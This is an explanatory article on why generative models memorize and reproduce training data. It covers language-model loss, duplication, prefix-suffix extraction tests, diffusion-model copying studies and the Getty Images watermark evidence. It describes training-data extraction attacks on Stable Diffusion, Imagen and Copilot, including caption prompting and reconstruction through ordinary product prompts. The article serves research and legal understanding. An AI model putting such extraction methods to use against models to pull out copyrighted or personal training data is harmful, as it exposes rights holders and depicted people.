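# What Watermarks and Verbatim Copies in AI Output Reveal About Duplicated Training Data and Memorization

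## How generative models learn, and what counts as memorization

Generative models produce text, pictures or other media after training on large collections of such material, much of it gathered from the web. Most of their output matches nothing in those collections. But occasionally a model reproduces a passage or photograph closely enough for a reader to recognize the source, and researchers, developers and courts have had to decide what such a copy reveals about the training data.

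Two cases show what the copies look like. Given the prompt "photo of two girls hugging", the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced a new picture with an imitation of the Getty Images watermark, the logo that the stock-photo agency prints across its pictures. The picture was later used as evidence in the English High Court case *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). In 2021 Copilot, a programming assistant built on a language model, suggested starting an empty file with the GNU General Public License, a standard licence for free software. GitHub (2021), which makes Copilot, reported that this text had appeared more than 700,000 times during Copilot's training.

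The girls in the picture were new and only the watermark matched something that already existed, whereas the licence text was itself a copy. Both outputs raise the question of whether the model has stored a particular item or learned a pattern common to thousands of items. The answer determines how much anyone can conclude from the match about the training data.

### The two training objectives

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (32,000 of them in Meta's first Llama models) as the next one. The result depends on the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. Before training the weights are random, and the predictions are useless. The training software then takes a stretch of real text, compares the prediction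 at each position with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the actual token becomes more probable. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, it tries to lower this quantity, the loss:

loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, given the tokens before it. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) give an example in *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay on memorization and copyright. A model trained on many fairy tales will very probably continue "once upon a" with "time". If Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" is also in the training data, the model will give "midnight" a little probability too. The objective does not distinguish learning English from memorizing one page, since both lower the loss.

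Stable Diffusion belongs to a different family, the diffusion models. In training, the software adds a random amount of noise to a picture, and the network estimates that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The loss is the squared difference between the estimated and actual noise. (Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, but the principle is the same.) To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. Different starting noise leads to a different picture.

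Neither kind of model needs access to its training data when it generates output. If an existing text or picture appears in the output and was not in the prompt, it must have come from the weights.

### Where repetition comes from

Much of the web exists in more than one place. Software archives and encyclopedias have mirrors, which are complete copies on other servers, and news sites reprint agency stories. People also repost pictures. When a Getty watermark turned up during the development of a later Stable Diffusion model, an employee at Stability AI blamed users who copy Getty's pictures to Pinterest. A crawler, the program that collects pages for a dataset, stores each copy as a separate item.

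Exact duplicates are items, or parts of items, that recur unchanged. Near-duplicates differ in small ways, such as a few replaced words or a different crop of a photograph. For example, GitHub traced one Copilot suggestion to coursework for a robotics class that people had uploaded in several variations. Templates produce boilerplate, which is standard text, such as a licence or a cookie notice, that appears in documents with little else in common.

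Quotations are easier to overlook, because the document around them is original. For *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) needed prose that could not have been in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1. They chose *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a novel published after the data had been collected, but found that it repeatedly quotes "The Raven". They had to remove the quoted lines before they could treat the book as unseen. They likewise count a near-duplicate of a training passage as part of the training data, because changing a comma does not make the content new.

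Developers can also repeat data deliberately by training on the whole set more than once. Each complete pass is called an epoch, so over three epochs a model trains 60 times on an item that has 20 copies in the set. The technical experts in the Getty case agreed that repetition, whether through copies or too many epochs, was the presumed main cause of memorization. They added that the item must also be an outlier, meaning that the network cannot easily represent it together with the rest of the data.

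Copilot's training used each file only once, so all of the repetition came from copies. GitHub examined 453,780 suggestions Copilot made to employees writing Python. After excluding short overlaps, stock sequences such as the Greek alphabet, and code that almost anyone would write the same way, it found 41 recitations. All of them occur in at least ten different files, and 35 occur in more than a hundred. This fits the experts' account, but it doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because programmers are also more likely to need code that many others have written.

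### Memorization, regurgitation and extraction

People use "memorization" loosely for both the state of a model and its output, but Cooper and Grimmelmann separate the two. They say a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model, by whatever means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Memorization in this sense is a property of the weights, present from the end of training even if nobody ever prompts the model. Regurgitation occurs when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted one, as Copilot did with the licence. Extraction is the narrower case in which the user set out to get the copy. GitHub's article includes an example of extraction, in which the writer deliberately steered Copilot into reciting another well-known text.

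The later paper by Cooper and colleagues describes memorization as information in the weights about a specific training sequence that leads the model to give that sequence an unusually high probability. This version is easier to work with because researchers can measure probabilities.

Regurgitation is evidence of memorization, but a model can memorize a great deal that it never outputs. Cooper and Grimmelmann offer an imperfect comparison to Google Books, which stores scans of entire books but permanently withholds one page in ten from its search previews. A chatbot's developer can likewise block copies with a filter without changing the model's weights. Copying also depends on the prompt. GitHub (2023) reported that Copilot's suggestions almost never matched public code when programmers were working in an existing application, but matched it far more often in an empty or nearly empty file.

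Some critics doubt that the copy is in the model. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over articles that ChatGPT had reproduced, the economist Tyler Cowen joked that the same articles could be found in a toothpick, given exact enough instructions for measuring it. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the instructions would already contain the articles, and that the same method would work for any other text. ChatGPT, by contrast, had continued the *Times* articles with long passages that were not in the prompt, which it cannot do for just any text.

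A model can memorize a text even if it stores only statistical patterns, which is how AI companies describe their models when they object to claims of memorization. Anthropic, for instance, told a court that its model Claude stores numerical parameters and not the texts of its training data. This is accurate in the sense that the weights contain no file with an article in it. But a pattern can be as broad as the fact that pictures labelled "4k uhd" are 3,840 pixels wide, or as narrow as the fact that "regarded" follows "widely" in the first sentence of a particular Douglas Adams novel. Enough narrow patterns together make up the text of the novel. Where along this scale a copy begins remains an open question, and researchers set different thresholds.

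Generalization, at the broad end of the scale, means performing well on new inputs by using patterns that many training items share. Cooper and Grimmelmann illustrate the difference with two generated pictures. Given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, Stable Diffusion produced a grainy but unmistakable copy of one training photograph of her. Another image generator, given a prompt for Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford, produced a scene that no one had ever photographed or filmed. The character was recognizable, which may matter in copyright law, but the picture as a whole did not copy any training image.

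One network can both generalize and memorize. The experts in the Getty case described networks that use most of their weights for general patterns and some for individual items. Memorization is not always a fault, since a user who asks for the fifty US states wants the exact list. With standard texts, it is harder to tell whether a model has memorized them. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a Mozilla Foundation licence header that a model could complete about as accurately from the surrounding text as from having trained on it.

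### Prefixes, suffixes and generation probability

To test a language model for memorization, researchers usually split a passage from its training data in two. They prompt the model with the first part, the prefix, and compare its continuation with the second part, the suffix. Each part is often 50 tokens long, or very roughly 40 words of English, but this length is only a convention. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open language model of that name, includes tests with 500 tokens in each part. A longer prefix tends to bring out more memorized text, because it narrows down what can follow. Using a much shorter suffix is risky, because a capable model will occasionally guess a ten-token suffix that was never in its training data. When Cooper and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia passages, the model matched unseen text about a quarter as often as text it had trained on.

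Many researchers count output as memorized only if it matches the training text exactly. Cooper and Grimmelmann reproduce a test in which the prefix was the start of an encyclopedia entry on a sea snail, *Conus patae*. The model continued with two correct sentences about the animal's sting but then printed the heading "Description" where the original has "Distribution", so the whole attempt counted as a failure. This standard may well undercount memorization, but the two sentences are weak evidence that the model had stored this particular entry, because they would suit an entry on any snail of the genus.

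The outcome also depends on decoding, the rule for choosing a token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a given prompt leads to a single continuation. Sampling, which most products use, draws the next token at random, favouring the more probable ones, so the continuation can differ each time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and top-k sampling limits it to the k most probable tokens. Researchers studying memorization often set k to 40.

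Under sampling, researchers can go beyond a yes or no and work out the generation probability, the chance that the model outputs one particular suffix after a given prefix. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens y₁ to yₘ:

P(suffix | prefix) = p(y₁ | prefix) × p(y₂ | prefix, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | prefix, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Apart from the prefix, this is the quantity whose logarithm appears in the training loss, so training raises it for every passage in the data, and again each time the passage is repeated. Anyone with access to the token probabilities can compute it in a single pass over the passage, without generating any text.

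Small differences in the probability of each token compound over a 50-token suffix. If each correct token has a probability of 0.99, the whole suffix has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If each has a probability of 0.9, the whole suffix has a probability of about 0.005. The last column below gives the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one exact copy. The chance of at least one copy in n attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the probability of the whole suffix.

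| Probability of each correct token | Probability of the whole 50-token suffix | Attempts for a 95% chance of one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 4 |
| 0.96 | 0.13 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 580 |
| 0.6 | 0.000000000008 | about 370 billion |

In all four rows, the correct token has more than half of the probability, so it is always the most probable one. Greedy decoding would therefore produce the full suffix on the first attempt, and a test that uses it would give all four passages the same score. With sampling, the first passage would appear often and the last one almost never.

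The two methods can also disagree in the other direction. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave a 13-billion-parameter Llama model a prefix from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation differed slightly from the novel, so the standard test recorded no extraction. Under top-k sampling, however, the model had a 0.1431 probability of producing the exact suffix, or about one in seven attempts. The greedy continuation was only slightly more probable, at 0.1477, and a third version with small changes had a probability of 0.0671. Counting all three as copies raises the chance of a copy to about 0.36.

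## Why diffusion models copy whole training images

The training objective of a diffusion model favors copies like the near-copy of Ann Graham Lotz's photograph. A model that minimized its training loss perfectly would generate only training images. Large image models mostly generate new pictures, so an explanation of copying has to cover both why networks usually stop short of that minimum and why some images are copied anyway.

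### The ideal denoiser

Estimating the noise in a picture is equivalent to estimating the clean picture, since subtracting the noise leaves the clean picture. The mathematics is easier to follow in terms of the clean picture. A function that estimates the clean picture from a noisy one is called a denoiser.

To a computer a picture is a long list of pixel values, so two pictures x and y have a distance ‖x − y‖, the square root of the sum of their squared differences. In training, the software picks an image xᵢ and adds random noise of standard deviation σ to every value, which gives a noisy picture x. The denoiser receives x and has to recover xᵢ. But many training images could have led to the same x, some more probably than others. The answer with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all these candidates, each weighted by the probability that it was the source. For normally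 distributed noise, the probability of getting from xᵢ to x is proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²). An image with mᵢ copies in the training set is also mᵢ times as likely to have been the one picked. The ideal denoiser is therefore:

D(x) = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …), where wᵢ = mᵢ · exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula with a separate term for every item. Grouping the identical items produces the factor mᵢ.

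When σ is very large, all the exponentials are close to 1 and the denoiser returns a blurry average of the whole training set. As σ falls, small differences in distance produce large differences in weight, until the nearest training image has nearly all the weight. Generation runs from high noise to low noise, so with this denoiser it ends at a training image. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, point out that the output would follow the distribution of the training set. An image that accounts for m of N items would be generated with probability m/N.

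Suppose the training set contains one copy of image A and 100 copies of image B, and A and B are 10 units apart. The ideal model would generate B 100 times out of 101 and A otherwise. The table shows B's share of the average when the noisy picture lies exactly at A.

| Noise level σ | B's share if B has 1 copy | B's share if B has 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
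| 3 | 0.004 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.000004 | 0.0004 |

At σ = 5, the 100 copies make the denoiser return something close to B even when its input is A. At σ = 2, they hardly matter. Duplicates therefore affect the result early in generation, when the picture is still mostly noise and could become either image. Near the end, the ideal denoiser reproduces A, which occurs once, as faithfully as B.

### Why most generated pictures are new

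*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that the correct denoiser for the underlying distribution does not have the lowest loss on a finite sample from it. A better network would therefore not avoid copying by learning what photographs look like in general. Networks generate new pictures only because training does not reach the lowest loss.

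In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) removed duplicates from a collection of celebrity portraits and trained pairs of networks on sets with no image in common. They then started both networks in each pair from the same noise. With up to 100 images per set, each network produced near-copies of its own training images. With 1,000, the output still resembled a training image but had distortions. With 100,000, the two networks produced almost the same face, and it no longer resembled any image in either set. Since the networks shared no training images, the face must have come from patterns common to both sets and biases built into the network's design, not from a stored image.

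Copying depends on training time as well as the number of training images. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale portraits and looked for copies throughout training. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. This rule misses perfect copies of any image that has an exact duplicate in the set, because the two distances are then equal. Picture quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per training image, which is about 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 10 million for 32,768. Larger networks reached both points sooner.

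Favero and colleagues found the same proportionality in image networks with about 500 million weights, in a diffusion model for text, and in Stable Diffusion when they trained it further on a small set. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of networks, training each network on only 2,048 portraits, and tracked the output during training. At first the two networks generated nearly identical pictures, but later each network's output moved towards its own training set. A network evidently learns shared patterns first and individual images afterwards, if training lasts long enough. The change is also gradual. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) describes output that becomes increasingly biased towards the training data over similar unseen data, without necessarily reproducing any one item.

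The delay has to do with the shape of the ideal denoiser. At low noise, its output jumps from one training image to another as the input crosses the boundary between them, and neural networks learn smooth functions faster than abrupt ones. Favero and colleagues split what the network has to learn into two parts. The first depends only on the underlying distribution, and the second pulls nearby pictures towards individual training images. In a simplified model of training, the time needed to learn the first part does not depend on the number of training images, while the time needed for the second grows at least in proportion to that number.

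Zhang and colleagues trained a two-layer network on five portraits and found the portraits themselves in its weights, one in each column. The same kind of network trained on 10,000 portraits contained general features of faces. This bears on the dispute about whether a model really contains copies of its training images, though nobody can read a photograph so directly from the weights of Stable Diffusion. In that model, the researchers found an indirect sign of memorization: memorized pictures strongly activated a few units, while new ones moderately activated many.

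Commercial models train on hundreds of millions of images or more. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) conjectures that, for most practical training sets, memorization would begin only after any reasonable training budget had run out. If that is right, an ordinary image in such a set should be fairly safe from being memorized, and the copies researchers have found must have some further cause.

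### Why duplicates come first

Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger training sets delayed copying in proportion to their size, even when every training step used every image. This ruled out the explanation that larger sets delay copying only because the network trains on each image less often in a given number of steps. The deciding factor was therefore each image's share of the loss, which is 1/n in a set of n different images.

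An image with m copies contributes m times as much to training, as if it belonged to a set m times smaller. If the rule of 300 steps per image carries over, an image that occurs once among 32,768 items takes about 10 million steps to memorize, and one with 100 copies takes about 100,000. At 100,000 steps, the network has only just learned to make good pictures. These figures are extrapolated from timings for whole datasets, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it. Extra epochs bring the whole set closer to the point where copying begins, without changing the relative weight of each image.

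An experiment with deliberate duplicates fits this account. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) trained a network for 500,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, after repeating 64 of the images between 2 and 800 times each. A third of the pictures the network generated (16,605 out of 50,000) were copies of one of those 64 images, though the images made up only about a fifth of the training set, counting repeats.

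The researchers also measured how firmly the network retained each image. At each noise level, they gave it the image and fed its output back in as the next input 50 times. They called the highest noise level at which the image survived its critical scale. The median was 0.142 for images that occurred once, almost the same as for images outside the training set (0.137). For images with eight or more copies, the medians lay between 1.04 and 1.43. The same images scored at most 0.27 in a network trained without the repeats, so the difference came from duplication rather than the images themselves. Beyond eight copies, a hundredfold increase in the number of copies raised the critical scale by a factor of only 1.38.

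The ideal denoiser behaves similarly. In the example above, image A has its own stable point up to σ = 5 if B has one copy, and up to about σ = 2.4 if B has 100. Doubling the distance between A and B would double both limits. López Amado and colleagues prove that, for a rare image beside a common one, the critical scale grows in proportion to the distance but only very slowly with the number of copies.

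An unusual image, far from all others, should therefore be easy to memorize even if it occurs once. To test this, they added increasingly unusual images to 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and generated 100,000 samples. No added image appeared in the output until it had about eight copies, however unusual it was. Yet the critical scale picked out coloured handwritten digits that occurred only once. Among the added images that never appeared in the output, it flagged 88% of these digits and 26% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The networks had memorized many pictures that they would almost never reproduce, because they take no prompt that could steer them towards a rare image.

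A second line of work suggests, by contrast, that models memorize typical items before unusual ones. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion models trained on 20,000 artificial strings of symbols. The researchers built the strings from nested parts, much as a picture contains objects and objects contain details, and made some parts much more common than others. The models copied strings composed of common parts first and unusual strings later, even when no string occurred twice. The paper reports the same preference in models of images. This result may be compatible with the earlier one, because one group measured what models output and the other measured what they retain. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the view of the experts in the Getty case that a memorized item must be an outlier. It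 also suggests that repeated parts can have some of the same effect as repeated images.

### Copies found in Stable Diffusion and Imagen

The first large search for copies used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model with 890 million weights. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, expected duplicated images to be by far the most likely to be copied, so they first looked for duplicates among the 160 million training images. Because comparing every pair pixel by pixel would have taken too long, they used CLIP, a network that summarizes the content of a picture in 512 numbers, and compared the summaries. They then took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all.

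The researchers searched these for copies by comparing the generated pictures with each other, without using the training images. Because 500 different starting points should lead to 500 different pictures, they flagged a result as probably memorized if at least ten were nearly identical. Ordinary distance measures gave many false alarms because they rated pictures with the same grey background as similar. So the researchers divided each picture into 16 tiles and judged a pair by its worst-matching tile.

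They compared the flagged pictures with the originals only after that step. In 94 cases, the root-mean-square difference between pixels was at most 0.15. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG causes a difference of about 0.02. They found 13 more near-copies by eye, for a total of 107. The copy of the Lotz photograph came from this study. More than half of the 107 show a recognizable person, and most of the others show products, logos or posters.

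The search found about one copied image for every 3,300 captions, and these were the captions most likely to produce copies. Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. This supports the idea that duplication makes copying more likely, but the search favoured duplicated images from the start, so it could not show how much less likely other images are to be copied. A separate attempt on the 10,000 most unusual training images recovered none.

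Carlini and colleagues ran a smaller search on Imagen, an unreleased Google model with 2 billion weights. Using captions from its 1,000 most duplicated training images, they found 23 copies, or 2.3%, against 0.03% for Stable Diffusion. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the Stable Diffusion search covered 350,000 images, including many with fewer duplicates. The results for unusual images are better evidence that Imagen memorized more. It reproduced three of its 500 most unusual training images, none of which had a duplicate. Carlini and colleagues attribute the greater memorization to Imagen's larger network and longer training on a smaller dataset. According to later work on when memorization begins, all three factors should make it start earlier.

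The researchers also extracted training images that had no duplicates in the data from small networks. Sixteen networks, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, produced 1,280 copied images in about a million attempts. A fixed threshold for the distance between generated and training images could not identify the copies, because nearly all the closest matches were plain blue skies or green landscapes. The researchers instead counted a generated image as a copy if it was unusually close to one training image compared with its distance from the 50 nearest training images.

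Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, used a broader definition, counting an output as replication if any object or background in it also appeared in a training image, even if the rest was new. They gave Stable Diffusion 9,000 random captions from a subset of its training data and searched that subset for matches with a copy-detection network. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, scored above the level at which they saw substantial copying. This rate is much higher than the other study's because partial copies counted and because the match could be any image in the subset, not just the caption's own. The rate probably understates replication from such captions, since the subset held only 12 million of more than 2 billion training images. But captions from the training data may trigger more copying than the prompts people normally write.

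Duplication contributed to copying here too, but only for close matches. Images in the subset had an average of 11.6 copies, while those that Stable Diffusion matched closely had 34.1. The training images nearest to generated pictures in general, most of them poor matches, had 3.1.

### The role of captions

Somepalli and colleagues noticed that certain phrases in a caption led the model to reproduce images from elsewhere in the training set. When a prompt contained "Canvas Wall Art Print", about one in five generated images showed the same sofa, whatever the art was supposed to depict.

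The ideal denoiser offers an explanation. López Amado and colleagues show that a caption affects it only by changing the weights of the training images, much as extra copies would. If 100 copies of a photograph share the same unusual caption, that caption gives the photograph nearly all the weight, however large the training set is. No one prompt would favor the photograph as strongly if each copy had a different caption.

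This would help explain why Stable Diffusion never reproduced most of the heavily duplicated images. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) found that the duplicates of exactly copied images shared a caption more often than the duplicates of other heavily duplicated images. Webster also found that exact copies were recognizable after a single denoising step, when other prompts had produced only a blur. An average over many different pictures is blurry, so a sharp first estimate suggests that one picture already has nearly all the weight in the average.

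Some of these pictures, which Webster calls template verbatims, matched a training image everywhere except in one region. For example, online shops had published the same photograph of a furnished room with many different carpets, and Stable Diffusion generated the room with the carpet in varying colours. The shops' pictures do not count as highly duplicated when compared as whole images, but everything except the carpet is repeated many times.

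Webster extracted 71 exact copies and 45 template copies from the first version of Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers had removed duplicates before training, yielded 4 exact and 21 template copies, though the article lists the exact copies only in its table and its text mentions none. The closed model Midjourney v4 yielded 2 exact and 8 template copies in a manual test of around 100 prompts. All three searches started from prompts that looked likely to produce copies, so the counts do not measure how often users would come across one.

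### Copying from ordinary prompts

Few people would type the full caption of a training image by accident, so Yarkoni and Livni (2025), in *Low Resource Reconstruction Attacks Through Benign Prompts*, tried phrases a customer might use. Print-on-demand shops place thousands of designs on the same product photographs, and these shops probably supplied many of Stable Diffusion's training images. Yarkoni and Livni collected about 108 product names, such as "unisex t-shirts", from old versions of the shops' websites. They combined each name with a simple description like "floral" or "blue" and generated 25 to 50 pictures per prompt.

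Yarkoni and Livni did not need the training data or its captions. To find repeated templates, they masked the part of each picture where the design goes and looked for near-identical surroundings. They then traced the originals through image search and the shops' own pages. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" could produce the face of a real person who had modelled shirts for a shop. Other pictures combined elements from several sources, such as a tattoo from one photograph in an otherwise different scene. Comparing whole images would not detect that kind of copy. Yarkoni and Livni's examples show that an ordinary prompt can trigger copying, but not how often this happens.

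The researchers also tried to produce this copying on purpose. They photographed a coffee mug in three places in their laboratory and pasted 18 patterns onto each photograph, which gave 54 images with captions such as "Floral Coffee Mug". After further training on these images, Stable Diffusion reproduced the laboratory scenes. Each combination of scene and pattern appeared only once, so a repeated background and a repeated caption phrase were enough to cause the copying. When they repeated the test with more realistic product pictures, the model no longer copied whole templates, but mixed them, altered details or reproduced single objects.

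López Amado and colleagues later found a way to locate the memorized part of such a picture. They calculated the critical scale for each region of an image in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with and without the caption. In one example, the caption changed the critical scale greatly in the room, which every generated version copied, and barely in the curtain, whose pattern varied. For a few images, memorization did not depend on the caption at all. When the researchers hid a quarter of such an image and gave no caption, the model restored the missing part accurately.

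Nearly all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. Yarkoni and Livni ran the prompts that had worked on it through Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux Schnell and Midjourney 6.1. These newer models still produced some recognizable templates, but fewer and usually less exact ones. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the short prompt for one beach towel no longer worked, but the full Amazon product description still produced distorted versions of the shop's photograph.

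## Why stock-photo watermarks appear in new images

When Stable Diffusion reproduces a stock agency's watermark, the picture around it is new, like the one of the two girls hugging. Its copies of a shop's template, by contrast, kept the same photograph and changed only the design on the shirt or towel. The best evidence on how watermarks end up in new pictures comes from the trial that featured the picture of the girls. The High Court's judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), covers the opinions of two technical experts, experiments by both sides and internal messages from Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion.

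### A repeated picture and a repeated mark

Getty overlays a translucent grey banner with its name on every picture on its websites. Its sister stock-image site, iStock, does the same with the iStock name. Only customers who buy a licence get a clean copy, so a crawler visiting the public pages collects watermarked versions. Stability admitted that about 12.3 million Getty items were in LAION-2B-en, a web dataset of more than 2 billion pictures with English captions.

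Getty's expert, Professor Farid, and Stability's expert, Professor Brox, agreed that Stable Diffusion draws these watermarks because it trained on pictures that carry them. They also agreed that those pictures probably had to be varied. If the watermark had appeared on only one photograph, even one with many copies, the model would have memorized the whole photograph and not just the watermark. To draw the watermark on a new picture, a model probably has to train on many different watermarked pictures with different captions.

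This fits the way a denoiser averages over training images. If the training set contains 200 copies of one watermarked photograph, the watermark and the scene always occur together, so any average that includes one includes the other. Averaging 200 different photographs with the same watermark blurs the scenes but leaves the watermark clear.

The experts could not say how many watermarked pictures must be in the training data for a model to reproduce the mark. They noted that Carlini and colleagues had found copies of images with between 200 and 3,000 duplicates, but they did not know whether a watermark needs a similar number. They were also unsure whether a watermark or a whole photograph is easier to extract. Someone looking for a memorized photograph can prompt the model with its original caption, but a watermark appears with many captions, so it is less clear what prompt to use.

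### How often a mark should appear

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 different pictures with "news photo" in their captions, and 200 of them have the same watermark. A model that fits the data well will match this proportion, just as it will match the proportion taken at night. Given the prompt "news photo", it will draw the watermark about a fifth of the time. Each photograph is only a thousandth of the group, so the scene under the watermark will usually be new.

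If the 200 marked pictures were instead 200 copies of one marked photograph, the mark would still appear about a fifth of the time, but always on the same scene. We can therefore tell the two cases apart only by the rest of the picture, not by how often the mark appears.

The ideal denoiser's first estimate during generation is an average of all 1,000 pictures and shows the mark at a fifth of its full strength. As the noise decreases, chance details make the mark look more or less likely to be there, and each new estimate strengthens that tendency until the mark is either fully present or gone. About one run in five ends with the mark.

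The share of marked pictures in the whole training set matters less than their share among pictures with similar captions. Even if the 200 marked pictures were a tiny part of the dataset, a fifth of the "news photo" outputs would carry the mark. How often users see the mark also depends on their prompts. If 2% of prompts ask for a news photo and no other prompt produces the mark, it will appear on 0.4% of all outputs.

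In February 2023, Stability's support staff similarly told a customer that certain words make a watermark more likely because pictures of that kind often had one. In an internal message from the same period, one employee wrote that a model in training still produced clearly visible watermarks, as expected, because half of the data had them. Five weeks later, another reported that an early version of the next release, Stable Diffusion XL, was drawing a watermark in "every other generation". The two proportions roughly match, but the messages do not establish that both employees meant the same model and dataset, so the match may be a coincidence.

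Whether this counts as memorization depends on which part of the behaviour is in question. The experts attributed the marks to memorization, and the weights must contain the logo's design, because general knowledge of photography would not lead a network to write "Getty Images" on a grey banner. But the design is a pattern shared by many training pictures. Two networks trained on separate halves of Getty's catalogue would presumably both learn to draw it, much as the paired networks of Kadkhodaie and colleagues drew the same face. The network has also learned which kinds of pictures tend to carry the logo, which is ordinary, if unwanted, generalization. A model can learn both the logo and where it tends to appear without memorizing any individual photograph.

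### Experiments with hidden marks

The court had no figures for how many marked pictures each version of Stable Diffusion trained on, so the trial could not test this account directly. Two groups of researchers came closer to a direct test by adding their own marks to training pictures. They used marks too faint for people to notice, so that owners could find out whether a model had trained on their work.

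In *Hey That's Mine! Imperceptible Watermarks are Preserved in Diffusion Generated Outputs*, Ditria and Drummond (2023) trained one network to draw 128 faint patterns and another to recognize them. They blended one pattern into every airplane picture in CIFAR-10, at 2.5% strength, and trained an ordinary diffusion model on the whole collection. Among the 12,800 pictures it generated, the airplanes overwhelmingly carried the airplane pattern. The other 127 patterns, which were on none of the training pictures, served as controls, and none showed a strong link to any one kind of picture.

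The researchers then marked only a fifth of the airplanes, or 2% of the collection. The mark was much weaker in the output but still detectable, with a signal that would arise by chance about once in 19,000 tests. It was also less distinct than in a test on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 kinds of pictures, where they had marked every picture of one kind, or only 1% of the collection. As with the news photos, the share of marked pictures within their own kind mattered more than their share of the whole collection.

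A network can also reproduce a mark along with a small detail of an image. Ditria and Drummond marked every portrait of a person wearing glasses in a collection of celebrity faces, 4.8% of the total. They then used a network trained on the collection to generate 1,024 new portraits. The mark appeared in all but one of the new portraits in which a classifier detected glasses. A comparison with the closest training photographs showed that the mark also appeared on new faces. The network had apparently learned the mark as part of what glasses look like.

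The mark has to be the same on every picture, or nearly so. In *DiffusionShield*, Cui, Ren and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of hiding a message in pictures. With one older method, which gives each picture a different pattern, their software could read 99.8% of the message's bits from the marked CIFAR-10 pictures but only 58% from pictures generated by a model trained on them. Guessing would give 50%. Their own method puts the same pattern on all of an owner's pictures. With it, they could read 99.9% of the bits from generated pictures, although the pattern changed each colour value by at most one step on a scale of 255. Another method with varying patterns also survived training, but it changed some values by as much as 65 steps.

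Cui and colleagues explain this with a mathematical analysis of two simple networks. An identical mark pushes the weights in the same direction every time it appears. Other features occur in only some pictures, and their effects partly cancel out early in training. The network therefore learns the mark first, even if it is fainter than any other feature. Getty's banner should be easier to learn for the same reason, and the photographer's name beneath it should be harder because it changes from picture to picture.

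The fainter a mark is, the more of the training pictures must carry it for the model to reproduce it. When only 1% of the pictures were marked, the fainter one-step pattern was lost, but a four-step pattern came through almost perfectly. Most of these tests used small networks and at most tens of thousands of pictures. In the test closest to a commercial product, Cui and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion further on marked pictures of Pokémon characters and read 93% of the bits from its output, though this took a stronger mark.

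### The marks people found in Stable Diffusion

Users noticed watermarks as soon as Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. One user asked for "vector art" of a factory, a flat, clean-edged style common in stock illustrations. One of the four resulting images clearly had the iStock watermark, and a second seemed to. In September, someone warned Stability that prompts with "vector art" produced this watermark very often. In October, another user wrote to Getty about a prompt that produced the watermark in well over half of the images.

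With version 2.1, one user's prompt for a Japanese temple garden produced something like Getty's grey stamp in half of the images. When the user listed "text" as something to leave out, a faint version of the stamp remained. Marks were much rarer with other prompts. Shortly before the first release, a Stability employee had seen a Getty-like mark in about one in 20 to 25 architectural renderings. These reports show that the rate depends heavily on the prompt, but they can't be used to estimate an average because they come from people who had noticed marks.

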